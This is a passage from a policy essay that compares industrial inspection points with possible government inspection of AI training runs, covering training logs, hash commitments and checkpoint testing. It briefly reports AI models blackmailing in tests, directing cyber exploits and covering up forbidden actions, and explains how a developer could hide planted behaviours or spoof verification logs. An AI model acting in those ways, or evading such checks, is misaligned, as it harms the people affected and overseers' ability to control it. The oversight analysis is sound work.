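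Passing the test was also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, as it would be in a welding shop whose welders practised only on test plates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than later models trained by the newer methods.

Some methods have had better results. In a separate experiment, documents about the company's principles, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked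 on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A safety method that reliably carried over from small models to larger ones could be qualified for a range of model sizes, as a welding procedure is qualified for a range of thicknesses.

But public benchmarks already measure those failures. Alignment training more generally has caveats that would keep a welding procedure from qualifying. Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work and that other developers may get different results.

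Better measurements may eventually make training runs easier to interpret. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If such measurements proved reliable, an inspector could check them during a run, much as a welding inspector checks the temperature of the plates. No one has yet shown that an inspector could use the method to decide which models to reject.

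Watching training is currently a weak way to predict how an honestly trained model will behave, but a better way to catch sabotage. In AuditBench, half of the 6,000 conversations used to implant a behaviour displayed it openly, so anyone who read a sample of the data would probably have noticed. A developer who expected inspectors would choose less obvious data, but would then have to implant the behaviour without examples that openly display it.

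### Recording the run and repeating parts of it

The main objection to sending an inspector to watch a training run is that everything that determines the result is a file or a setting, which a computer can record more completely than a person could. A visitor to a data centre sees racks of machines and hears fans, but has no equivalent of the arc a welding inspector can watch or the plate temperature they can measure. The developer could log the run, and a verifier could later repeat parts of it to check the log.

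Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), under the name "proof of training data". In outline it works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and logs the data, code, settings and random numbers used between one checkpoint and the next.
2. It gives the verifier a hash of each file as it goes along. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The developer has therefore committed itself to the record without revealing it.
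3. After the run, the verifier chooses some intervals at random.
4. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training with the logged data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The match need not be exact, because processors may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Over a whole run these differences grow until the final weights no longer agree, but over a short interval they stay small, so the verifier can accept any result within a set tolerance. Choi and colleagues added a test that relies on a model fitting examples unusually well for a short time after seeing them. If a checkpoint doesn't fit the data logged just before it this well, the log is probably false.

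The cost depends on how small a falsification the verifier wants to catch. If the developer has falsified a share *f* of the intervals and the verifier repeats *k* of them, chosen at random, the chance of selecting at least one false interval is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took about 977,000 GPU-hours, or $1.95 million at $2 an hour. If Ai2 had divided it into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 30 of them would have cost a verifier about $59,000.

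| Intervals falsified | Chance that the verifier repeats at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 96% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 3% |

A small sample is therefore likely to catch a developer who lied about much of the run, but unlikely to catch a small insertion. Small insertions matter, as the 3 million tokens of advice conversations showed. A data set of that size would fit many times over inside just one of the 1,000 pretraining intervals, each of which would contain 5.5 billion tokens. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their methods could check a rule about 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

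The later stages are small enough to repeat in full. The four parallel runs of supervised fine-tuning for Olmo 3 took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000. A verifier who repeated all of them would not need to rely on luck. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates its own training material. The verifier can repeat the weight updates from logged attempts, but must also confirm that the model produced those attempts and that the scores are genuine. The 21-day continuation that produced Olmo 3.1 Think took about 113,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it would cost around $226,000. These are rental prices for ordinary machines, and specially secured ones would cost more.

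### Why the records still need protection

Repeating an interval proves only that the logged data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next. A dishonest developer could try to design data that passes the check while concealing what happened, or keep its changes within the permitted tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting such spoofing as an unsolved research problem. The verifier also needs machines that the developer can't tamper with, and the developer needs assurance that the verifier won't steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest separate computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, but these would have to be built.

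Repeating the interval also cannot reveal work that the developer left out of the log. A company could train the declared model honestly, then train a copy further elsewhere. A verifier could compare the declared work with the total computing done at the site, estimated with power meters or similar sensors, but a short fine-tuning run could be too small to distinguish from the estimate's error. Confirming that the developer releases the model the verifier checked is a separate task for pre-deployment evaluation.

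Other researchers have tried to make the record itself trustworthy. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that nobody can validate a model's claimed origin by retraining it, because retraining is expensive and its results vary. They want a trusted system or third party to record and certify each step as it happens. Their demonstration used a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip measures the machine's software at startup, then issues a certificate that ties the model's weights to the code and data used to train it.

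The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet also acknowledge that it does not detect poisoned data, meaning data that someone has altered to plant a fault. If a developer used a poisoned file, the certificate would accurately record its use. Work since then has mostly combined methods. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, outside sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They judge that it will probably be possible to evade the technical options until researchers make substantial progress.

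An inspector who trusts the developer can learn more from a good log than from attending, because the log contains far more than a visitor could see. If the inspector suspects the developer, records assembled after the event reveal less than attendance, since the developer could have written them to fit its claims. This disadvantage is much smaller when the developer handed over hashes during the run and the verifier can repeat the work on secure machines.

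### What still has to happen during the run

Someone has to secure the evidence while training is under way, because a hash handed over a year later doesn't prove what the file contained during the run. This doesn't necessarily require a person to attend a stage of training. An inspector could visit before training starts to inspect and seal the recording equipment, then make unannounced visits to check the seals. In an inspection plan, the first visit would be a hold point and the later ones surveillance. The developer could train without interruption between visits, and an inspector could test the saved checkpoints afterwards.

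An early test is still worth running when a fault would be expensive to correct, even if the same evidence would be available at the end. An inspector who finds a serious problem in the pretraining data after a week saves the developer the remaining weeks of training. The developer has its own reasons to run such a test, so an outside hold is most useful where the developer would prefer to continue anyway.

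However good the records are, developers have a reason to stop work at certain points, because a model can act during training and internal deployment. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A perfect log would help investigators reconstruct such an attack, but only after it had happened. A hold before a developer gives a partly trained model internet access would come before the dangerous step, like the Northern Territory's hold point before blasting.

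## What mandatory inspection points have achieved in industry

Most of the evidence on whether inspection points work comes from official inquiries and regulators' statistics. None of these sources compares similar jobs with and without the points, so they cannot show how much harm the points prevented. Inquiries also overrepresent failures, because governments open them after an accident or a scandal, while a bad weld that an inspector rejects and the shop repairs may be recorded only as a line in a file.

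The cases still show what happens to inspection points over years of tight budgets and deadlines. They come from the Space Shuttle, US nuclear power plants, a railway station in Hong Kong and tall residential buildings in England.

### Fewer inspections on the Space Shuttle

Contractors did most of the work of preparing a Shuttle for flight. At hold points, which NASA called government mandatory inspection points, a NASA inspector had to check the contractor's work and stamp the paperwork.

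The Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at how NASA checked its contractors. *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), a working paper by one of the board's groups, gives the number of inspections at NASA's Kennedy centre, which prepared the Shuttles for launch, and its Marshall centre, which oversaw their engines, boosters and fuel tanks.

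| Centre and year | Contractors' inspections | NASA's inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1989 | 300,000 | 44,000 |
| Kennedy, 2003 | 140,000 | 8,500 |
| Marshall, 1990 | 821,000 | 49,000 |
| Marshall, 2002 | 461,000 | 13,700 |

At Kennedy, NASA cut its own inspections by 81 percent, while the contractors cut theirs by 53 percent. Launches fell only from eight in 1991 to six in 2002, so a lighter workload explains little of the change.

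NASA had a reasonable case for shortening its list of mandatory inspection points. It did so after a rigorous review of the most critical tasks and of work that nobody could observe later, the stages where engineers most want a hold point. Inspectors still checked the most critical tasks every time.

But once NASA had settled the list, Kennedy found it very hard to change. Managers believed the number of inspections was based on sound engineering and needed no adjustment. Inspectors asked for a final look at each main engine before it left the workshop, where it sat on a rotating stand and was easiest to examine. Managers repeatedly refused over about two years, saying they had too few staff, and the inspectors kept doing the check informally.

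Marshall kept more flexibility by turning many of its former mandatory points into "surveillance opportunities", which its inspectors could attend if they wished. Thiokol, which made the booster motors, telephoned 15 minutes before each one and, by agreement, did not wait for an inspector. These were in effect witness points with very short notice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's working paper describes Marshall's arrangement as the better of the two, partly because the centre used what its inspectors saw to decide where to look next.

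Inspectors at Kennedy had little freedom to look beyond the list. Brigadier General Duane Deal, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, described their position in a supplement to the board's *Report Volume II* (2003). Their job descriptions required independent surveillance of the contractor, but the manager of the quality programme discouraged unscheduled checks of hardware. According to testimony, the manager threatened inspectors who made them, even after one of these checks had found equipment marked "ground test only" installed on a Shuttle. The inspectors drew up a surveillance programme, and the Shuttle programme's management agreed that Kennedy needed it. Kennedy never introduced it, and nobody told the Shuttle managers that it hadn't.

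Deal wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a manager who opposed a new inspection point would have to justify the refusal. He also proposed that nobody could remove a point without the agreement of the engineers responsible. The supplement gives Deal's own views, but the full board also found Kennedy's mandatory inspections inadequate and difficult to expand. NASA's plan for returning the Shuttle to flight included a more responsive system for updating the points (NASA, 2007).

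The board did not blame the cuts for the loss of Columbia. A team of 445 people later reviewed about 16,500 work documents and found only one matter that might be related to the accident. It concerned the part of the fuel tank that shed the foam. The case is therefore evidence that a system of inspection points can decay, but it is not an example of a missing inspection that killed people.

### Nuclear plants that already had the rules

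In the early 1980s, several US nuclear plants had such serious design or construction faults that Congress passed a provision, known as the Ford Amendment, ordering the NRC to find out why. The owners of one plant, Zimmer in Ohio, considered it almost finished when the NRC halted safety-related construction in 1982. They eventually converted it to burn coal.

*Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984; NUREG-1055) gave Congress the NRC's answer. According to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, the study traced the major problems to the failure or inability of some utilities' managers to run their projects properly. The companies were already subject to Appendix B, including its rule on hold points, so a lack of rules was not the explanation.

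That diagnosis fits Appendix B, which lets the company building the plant release its own hold points. If the company is badly run, the managers responsible also choose the hold points, hire the inspectors and set the deadline for signatures. Adding more hold points of this kind would produce more signatures, but no outsider would be in a position to notice if they were no longer reliable.

Altman and colleagues therefore looked beyond the inspection of individual pieces of work. They wanted the NRC to examine whether an applicant could manage construction before giving it a permit, and they favoured readiness reviews at successive stages of a project. At a readiness review, the builder has to show that its designs, staff and procedures are fit for the next phase before starting it. This is also a hold point, but because it covers an organisation's preparations rather than a finished weld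 or a bed of reinforcing steel, it can catch a problem that would otherwise produce hundreds of bad welds.

"Poor management" is an uncertain diagnosis because it is easy to make once a project has failed, and a utility that finished its plant on time might have had many of the same weaknesses. A reviewer who has to judge management in advance has a much harder task.

### Missing forms at Hung Hom station

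MTR Corporation, Hong Kong's railway operator, managed the expansion of Hung Hom station, with Leighton Asia as the main contractor. When Leighton reached a hold point, such as the inspection of reinforcing steel before concrete covered it, it was supposed to send MTR a Request for Inspection and Survey Checks (RISC) form. The form was both the notice to the inspector and the record that the inspection had taken place.

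In January 2019 MTR told the government that about 40 percent of the RISC forms for the station's north approach tunnel were missing, as Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. There had also been unauthorised work. A Commission of Inquiry was already examining the station's platform structure, including allegations that workers had cut the threaded ends off reinforcing bars. These ends are meant to screw into connectors that join one bar to the next, so a bar with a shortened end can look connected from outside but carry less load. The government extended the inquiry to cover the missing forms.

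If a form is missing, an engineer might still have inspected the steel after a telephone call and never done the paperwork. But once the concrete is in place, an unrecorded inspection is little use to anyone who doesn't trust the engineer. They can only calculate whether the structure would be safe if some of the steel were defective, or break into the concrete and look.

Investigators opened up parts of the platform structure. At one point, 13 of the 48 bars they had checked (27 percent) were embedded less than the required 37 millimetres, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hung Hom station at risk of cracking due to being overloaded*. If those 48 were a random sample, the true share of substandard bars could plausibly have been anywhere from about 17 to 41 percent. However, these bars were not in the tunnel with the missing forms, and the figures can't show whether work without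 a form was worse than work with one.

The commission submitted its final report in March 2020, and the Hong Kong government announced its publication on 12 May in *Government releases and responds to Final Report of Commission of Inquiry*. The station extension was safe and "fit for purpose", according to The Standard's *MTR Corp Leighton Asia called to account on Hung Hom scandal*. But the commission found serious deficiencies in how MTR and Leighton managed the project. It also criticised the government's oversight, including the Highways Department's failure to detect the deficiencies and repeated failure to act.

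This was probably because the design had enough reserve strength to tolerate some bad connections, not because the forms didn't matter. Structural engineers deliberately include such a reserve, and they know roughly how large it is. The developer of an AI model has no comparable way to calculate how many faults in its safety training the model can tolerate. If the developer's records went missing, an inspector would have to rely on testing the finished model.

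### A legal stop for tall buildings in England

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in 2017. The Building Safety Act followed in 2022. Since October 2023, developers of tall residential buildings in England have had to get the Building Safety Regulator's approval for the design and construction plans before they start building, a check called Gateway 2. Much of the work on existing towers, including the replacement of dangerous cladding, needs the same approval.

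By law the regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. Gateway 2 is still a hold point, because the developer can't start without approval even if the regulator misses the deadline.

The regulator missed those targets by far. For new buildings, the median time to approval was 43 weeks in August 2025, and the regulator approved only 39 percent of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). Waiting times have since fallen. The table compares figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November, from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), with figures for 11 May to 1 August 2026, from FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors.

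| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time and approval rate, May to August | Median time and approval rate, to 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 12 weeks | 22 weeks, 91% | 20 weeks, 95% |
| Remediation, such as new cladding | 8 weeks | 34 weeks, 85% | 32 weeks, 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 32 weeks, 77% | 30 weeks, 91% |

Several reforms led to the improvement. In August 2025 a specialist Innovation Unit took over applications for new buildings. The regulator adopted a separate plan for external remediation in April 2026, and by November it had reduced its backlog of 2024 remediation cases from 42 to five. It also began to process refurbishment cases in batches. Construction Management (2026) reported a median of 11 weeks for the first 82 decisions, but 758 cases had entered the process, and easy cases tend to be decided first. Refurbishments overall still took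 30 weeks in the autumn.

The approval rates overstate how often applications succeeded, because they leave out those that the regulator ruled invalid or the applicant withdrew. Between May and August there were 300 of those, compared with 340 decisions. The regulator approved 82 percent of the applications it decided, but about 44 percent of all those that left the system. For internal refurbishment, the second figure was about 30 percent.

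It is also unclear why approvals have risen so much. Developers may be sending in better designs, and the regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50 percent faster. Staff may be helping applicants correct mistakes that would once have led to a refusal. Or the regulator may be applying a lower standard. Construction Management mentions a minimum target of 65 percent approvals for 2026. That is an odd target for a safety check, since the right rate depends on what applicants submit. The published rates don't separate refusals for a dangerous design from refusals for a missing document.

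The delays also prolong danger when the work is meant to remove a hazard. Residents of a tower with dangerous cladding remain at risk while the regulator considers the plan to replace it. But Gateway 2 is not the only thing holding up new homes. About 24,700 homes that have passed it are under construction, but builders have yet to start on another 24,800 that have approval.

Developers can also lengthen the queue by all applying at once. A new charge on residential building, the Building Safety Levy, took effect on 1 October 2026. Applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 34 in August and 64 in September, then dropped to six in October. The regulator had expected and prepared for this surge, but an inspectorate staffed for an average month will always struggle with one.

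If builders had been allowed to start after 12 weeks without an answer, work on more than half of the new buildings approved in the autumn could have begun before the regulator had decided. The hold ensured that these buildings were examined first, despite the delays. It is still unknown whether the examination made them safer. No new building that passed Gateway 2 has yet reached the final assessment at Gateway 3, the check before residents move in.

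### How inspection points fail

Too many points and too few inspectors are the same problem, and authorities have handled it differently. Kennedy dropped points, Marshall let work go ahead without the inspector, and England's regulator has made builders wait. Kennedy then refused new points because of the shortage, so the number of inspectors influenced what it considered worth inspecting.

AI training would leave inspectors less time to catch up. Ai2 completed mid-training of its largest Olmo 3 model in about a day and a half, and a 20-week queue would last longer than the model's entire development run. An authority would have to choose very few stages to inspect or have inspectors ready before the developer reached them.

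People who have to sign off on a very large number of tasks can also start signing out of habit. A single round of Shuttle maintenance included about 730,000 tasks that a technician had to stamp. When the team of 445 reviewed the paperwork after the accident, it recorded 310 cases of documents with steps still open. That is a small number relative to the volume of paperwork, but each case had passed three or more layers of review that should have caught it. Adding another reviewer may do little if everyone assumes that someone else has read the page.

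A signature is also worth less if inspectors feel unable to withhold it. NASA's inspectors could reject work with a hexagonal stamp. Between October 2000 and March 2003 they used it 20 times in the 141,247 inspections where they could have, or about once in every 7,000. The contractor's work may have been very good, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's working paper gives other reasons for the low number. Inspectors felt that they lacked the authority to reject work, or that managers discouraged it. Some sources said that inspectors had previously used the stamp as a "hammer" against the contractor. When inspectors found a fault, they usually refused to sign and came back after the contractor had fixed it, and nobody counted those visits.

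This informal practice may have helped get many defects repaired quickly and kept relations friendly, but it also left NASA without the information it needed to decide which inspections were worth keeping. If nobody records failures at an inspection point, it looks useless in the records, even if the inspector sends work back every week. A plan should therefore require the inspector to record the result of the first attempt, including faults that the manufacturer corrects on the spot.

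Schedule pressure acts mainly on whoever has the power to release the work. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, NASA learned that several of the rings attaching the Shuttle's boosters to its fuel tank had tested well below the minimum strength. To keep to the launch schedule, the chair of a review meeting waived the requirement that the rings withstand 1.4 times the greatest expected load. In inspection terms this was a concession, since NASA accepted a known shortfall. The check had found the problem, and the weak point was the decision that followed. Deal also noted that Kennedy's heads of safety and quality held a lower grade than the launch director, which would have made it harder for them to win an argument about a launch date.

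Inspectors may also be given authority only after a job has started. The Shuttle's bolt catchers caught the remains of explosive bolts when a booster separated. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA handed responsibility for mandatory inspections at the bolt catchers' manufacturer to a defence contracting agency in November 1996, about a year after the manufacturer had received its first order. An inspector who starts a year into a job may have to accept the early work based on its records.

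### Defects that inspectors found

There is good evidence that close inspection finds serious defects. In July 1999, five seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a short circuit cut power to two of the six computers controlling its main engines. NASA traced the fault to a damaged wire and ordered a thorough inspection of the wiring. Engineers and planners expected 500 to 700 problems, but inspectors found 4,884, of which 1,890 were serious enough for a formal problem report. Boeing, which did the work, doubted that routine inspections would have found them all.

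Inspection had probably caused some of the damage to the Shuttle's wiring. The damage was worst where people had most often climbed in for inspection and maintenance, moving cables aside or stepping on them. A later inspection of Discovery also found many faults in areas people rarely entered, so foot traffic explained only part of the damage. Testing would not wear out an AI model, but giving inspectors access to its weights creates another chance for someone to steal them.

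A failure in flight revealed the wiring faults. The short bars at Hung Hom were found after allegations about the workmanship, and an inspector apparently found the "ground test only" part by looking where no list required it. These discoveries support surveillance and special investigations more directly than scheduled hold points. They also show that work can pass all its scheduled inspections and still contain many defects.

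Scheduled inspection points probably get more defects fixed than such cases suggest. A contractor who expects an inspector has a reason to fix faulty work beforehand, and the inspector never records those defects. Advance notice also gives a dishonest contractor time to hide faults, so a low number of recorded defects could reflect either good work or concealment.

Authorities could measure inspectors more directly by planting known faults and counting how many the inspectors catch. Airports test security screeners this way, with dummy weapons in luggage. Leaving a deliberately bad weld in a working reactor would be dangerous, but a developer can put a fault into a copy of an AI model and delete the copy afterwards. The auditing games already test researchers with planted faults, and a government could set the same test for its inspectors before giving them the power to release a model.

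## Inspection points before and during pretraining

A government with few inspectors can't watch all of a pretraining run that lasts for weeks or months, so it has to choose when to inspect. An inspector would have something to check at each of the five points below, but only some justify making the developer wait. Writers on AI policy speak of gates and approvals rather than hold points and witness points, so the last column is an inference from industrial practice.

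| Moment | What the inspector compares | Point that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | Declared chips, time and computation with a legal threshold | Review point |
| Approval to start | Expected abilities with safeguards and site security | Hold point |
| Freezing of data and configuration | Files in use with the approved files | Hold point at the start and for major changes |
| Tests of checkpoints | Results with the developer's forecast | Witness point |
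| Extending or ending the run | Computation used with the amount approved | Hold point for an extension |

### Notice of a planned run

A notice to the authority lists who is about to train a model, where, on how many chips and with how much computation. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight in use for every token of training text.

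Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model, Beam, that has 501.3 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them on any one token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An inspector who has such figures in advance can check whether the declared chips and time match the declared computation, and ask about a large gap.

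A review point is enough at this stage. A hold isn't justified because nothing is hidden yet and a wrong figure is easy to correct. But an authority can't attend any part of a run it doesn't know about.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how notifying the government about training runs could gradually give way to needing approval for them. In the first of four phases, companies tell the government about their largest planned runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment covering expected abilities, security and testing plans, on which outside assessors could comment. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. In inspection terms, the developer's submission would start as a notice that requires no response, then become a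 review point and finally a hold point.

Belfield's second phase tightens security, the third deals with developers who give no notice of a training run, and the fourth gives regulators a say over release. In the third phase, auditors would receive usage reports from large data centres and might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is being used for an undeclared run, which the authorities could then halt. Companies that refused oversight would no longer be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

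### Approval to start

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is an early and unusually detailed design for an approval process, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It has five phases: planning, preparation, training, proof of compliance, and the period after deployment. The developer needs the regulator's consent to move from each phase to the next.

The process covers runs above 10^26 operations, and the regulator could also include a slightly smaller run or one with a novel design. Beam's pretraining is a factor of 30 below that threshold. Reflection rates the model's effect on the most serious risks as limited, so excluding it may be right. But as developers learn to train more capable models with the same computation, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that warrant inspection.

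Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. The application describes the model's design, its training data and where the developer plans to deploy it. It gives the number of operations for each stage and forecasts the model's test scores at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each forecast. The developer must also describe its safety measures and the security of every site that will hold the weights. The safety measures should cope with abilities somewhat beyond the forecast.

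A board of independent experts and government officials then checks the application, especially the forecasts. The developer has good reason to make these accurate, because a forecast that is too high obliges it to pay for stronger safeguards, and one that is too low risks a pause when the model does better than expected.

Parts of such a forecast can be very accurate. Reflection trained a series of smaller models, extrapolated from their results, and found that the base version of Beam performed as predicted. But Reflection was forecasting how well the model would predict unseen code and web text, which is a poor guide to when it could help someone build a weapon. Salvador warns that abilities can appear in sudden jumps that these methods may miss.

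The best argument for a hold point at this stage is security. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the protection has to be in place before training produces weights worth stealing.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a stricter hold for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Before pretraining, the technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that going ahead is acceptably safe), and a board would have to accept it by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that adopts a hold point should know that it is in effect a ban if nobody can meet the acceptance criteria.

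### Freezing the data and configuration

Approval covers one particular run, so the inspector needs to know that the developer is training the model it described. A simple check is to compare the hashes of the data files during training with the hashes taken at launch. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil language model, reports that its developers did this every hour for the first day and every two hours after that, and the hashes matched every time. An outside inspector could receive the same hashes automatically. Depositing the first set takes little time and has to happen before the run, so it can share a hold point with the approval to start.

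Large runs rarely stay unchanged, though. Reflection froze its software at launch but still had to add repairs, and it restarted the run with a batch of them for the last 20 percent of the steps. The share of machine time that produced lasting progress rose from 73 to 92 percent. The Institute of Foundation Models, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, went further and changed the mixture of training data for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) after 7.05 trillion of 15.1 trillion tokens.

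An inspector should treat changes to a training run differently depending on whether they affect what the model learns, much as the welding code separates essential variables from the rest. Better detection of faulty hardware doesn't affect what the model learns, so a record for later review is enough. A new data mixture does, and the developer's forecast may no longer apply, so that change should require a hold. The developer can avoid a delay by submitting the new mixture weeks ahead, so that the inspector can release it before the run reaches that point.

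*Interactive Training 2* (2026) describes software that lets people or automated controllers request changes to a live training run through a common interface, and records each decision and its outcome in a journal. An inspector could compare the journal with the approved configuration. The software's developers say that high-stakes use would also need approval gates, and requiring the inspector's consent could serve as one.

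### Testing copies while the run continues

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run at constant speed. The inspector tests the model at one-sixteenth of the planned computation and again each time the total doubles. Because the speed is constant, each share of the computation takes the same share of the 90 days. The last column shows how much the total would grow if training continued during a week of tests.

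| Share of planned computation | Day | Growth during a week of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6 | 124% |
| 1/8 | 11 | 62% |
| 1/4 | 23 | 31% |
| 1/2 | 45 | 16% |
| All | 90 | None, as the run has ended |

Doubling suits pretraining because a model's prediction error tends to fall by a similar proportion each time the computation doubles. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, as of 2025 OpenAI's framework called for testing new models at every doubling of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better methods, while Anthropic used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. In the example run, a fourfold interval would give tests on days 6, 23 and 90, and a sixfold interval only on days 6 and 34.

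Calendar intervals are a poor substitute for inspection points based on computation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the technology company G42 half marks for the frequency of its evaluations, partly because its six-month cycle does not take computation into account. Beam's pretraining and main reinforcement-learning run took about 50 days in total, so both could start and finish between two six-monthly reports.

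Under the doubling schedule, the second half of the run has no test until the end. If the example developer changed its data at the same point in its run as in K2-Horizon's, on about day 42, the test on day 45 would show little of the effect. An extra test around day 68, at three-quarters of the computation, would be sensible.

None of the tests before day 90 requires the run to stop. Reflection saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or roughly every 17 minutes, with negligible effect on training. The Agaram developers copied their newest checkpoint to another machine about every two hours and tested some of the copies there while training continued. Developers delete old checkpoints to save space, so the plan should specify which ones the developer must keep in case an inspector arrives late. For K2-Horizon, the institute usually kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps.

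So most points during the run can be witness points, at which the developer hands over a checkpoint and carries on.

However, the inspector can't simply load the file and ask it questions. For its larger models, the institute behind K2-Horizon kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at its peak until pretraining ended, then averaged the last few checkpoints, which has much the same effect as lowering the rate gradually. Testing a single checkpoint from the middle of such a run would therefore probably understate what the model has learned. The checkpoint is also a base model, which follows instructions poorly. Salvador suggests fine-tuning the copy before testing it, and running tests that need few resources very often but the full set less often.

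This preparation requires computing power and the developer's help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) looks at stationing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where some developers may be more willing to give them access to models and sensitive training materials. These evaluators could also check whether a company was keeping to agreed compute limits.

In Salvador's scheme, the developer runs the tests and the regulator compares the scores with the forecasts. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts are much higher, the developer must also strengthen safety and security. The board may force a pause in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. It may also pause a run that it would probably not have authorised if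 it had known the new forecast. The arrangement resembles a witness point in South Australia, where work continues unless the department objects.

A proposal on an online forum would give inspectors more power. It sets two thresholds for training compute. Above the lower threshold, government or international inspectors must test the model for dangerous abilities at various points during the run, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget. They may pause training at any time if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer may appeal. Above the higher threshold, training is forbidden unless a board of experts and the participating states agree to an exception.

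Reserving a share of the computing budget is a good idea because inspectors then don't have to ask the developer for machines. But inspectors may hesitate to use an open-ended power to pause, as NASA's inspectors hesitated to use their rejection stamp, especially if nobody has fixed in advance what result would justify a pause. Salvador's tolerance ranges come closer to acceptance criteria.

### When the run has to stop

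A true hold is necessary when continuing could do harm before the test results arrive. Few parts of pretraining meet that condition, because the model is only learning to predict text and nobody has to connect it to anything. One exception is a jump in ability that makes the weights far too valuable to thieves for the site's level of security. Another is a limit on computation or ability set by law or treaty, since the developer breaks the rule by exceeding the limit. A hold also makes sense if staff want to start using a checkpoint for real work, but it needs to cover only that use, and training can continue.

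The inspector can't always know in advance which point will need a hold. A practical rule would be to let the run continue during tests but stop it automatically if a score passes a limit set before launch. That limit needs some margin for the early tests, because the model keeps training while they run. If tests on the day-6 checkpoint take a week, the model will have had more than twice as much training by the end as the copy the inspector examined. The same delay matters much less at day 45, when a week adds a smaller share of the total training.

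Stopping is technically easy. Beam's run recovered from 103 interruptions, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to full speed. Waiting for inspections would add much more time. If the example developer had to stop for a week at each of the four points before the end, the 90-day run would take 118 days.

A stop also needs a defined scope. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pause training and fine-tuning of that model, and of similar ones, until it has analysed the problem and put precautions in place. If the pause covered only the failed run, the developer could use the same chips to train a near-copy. The paper also repeats earlier advice that developers plan other work for the idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

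Some stops will come from people who aren't inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Prolonging the pause would require increasingly senior approval. Staff who watch the run every day may notice trouble weeks before the next scheduled test.

### Extending or ending the run

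Plans change quickly once a run has started. The first budget for Agaram allowed 140 hours of training, less than the 146 to 149 that the developers expected to need, and they raised it nineteen minutes after launch. The increase hardly mattered for a run on eight chips. In a very large run, the same decision could produce a more capable model than the one the regulator approved. The inspector should compare the computation used so far with the authorised total, and training beyond that total should wait for a release. The developer can request the release early enough to avoid stopping the run.

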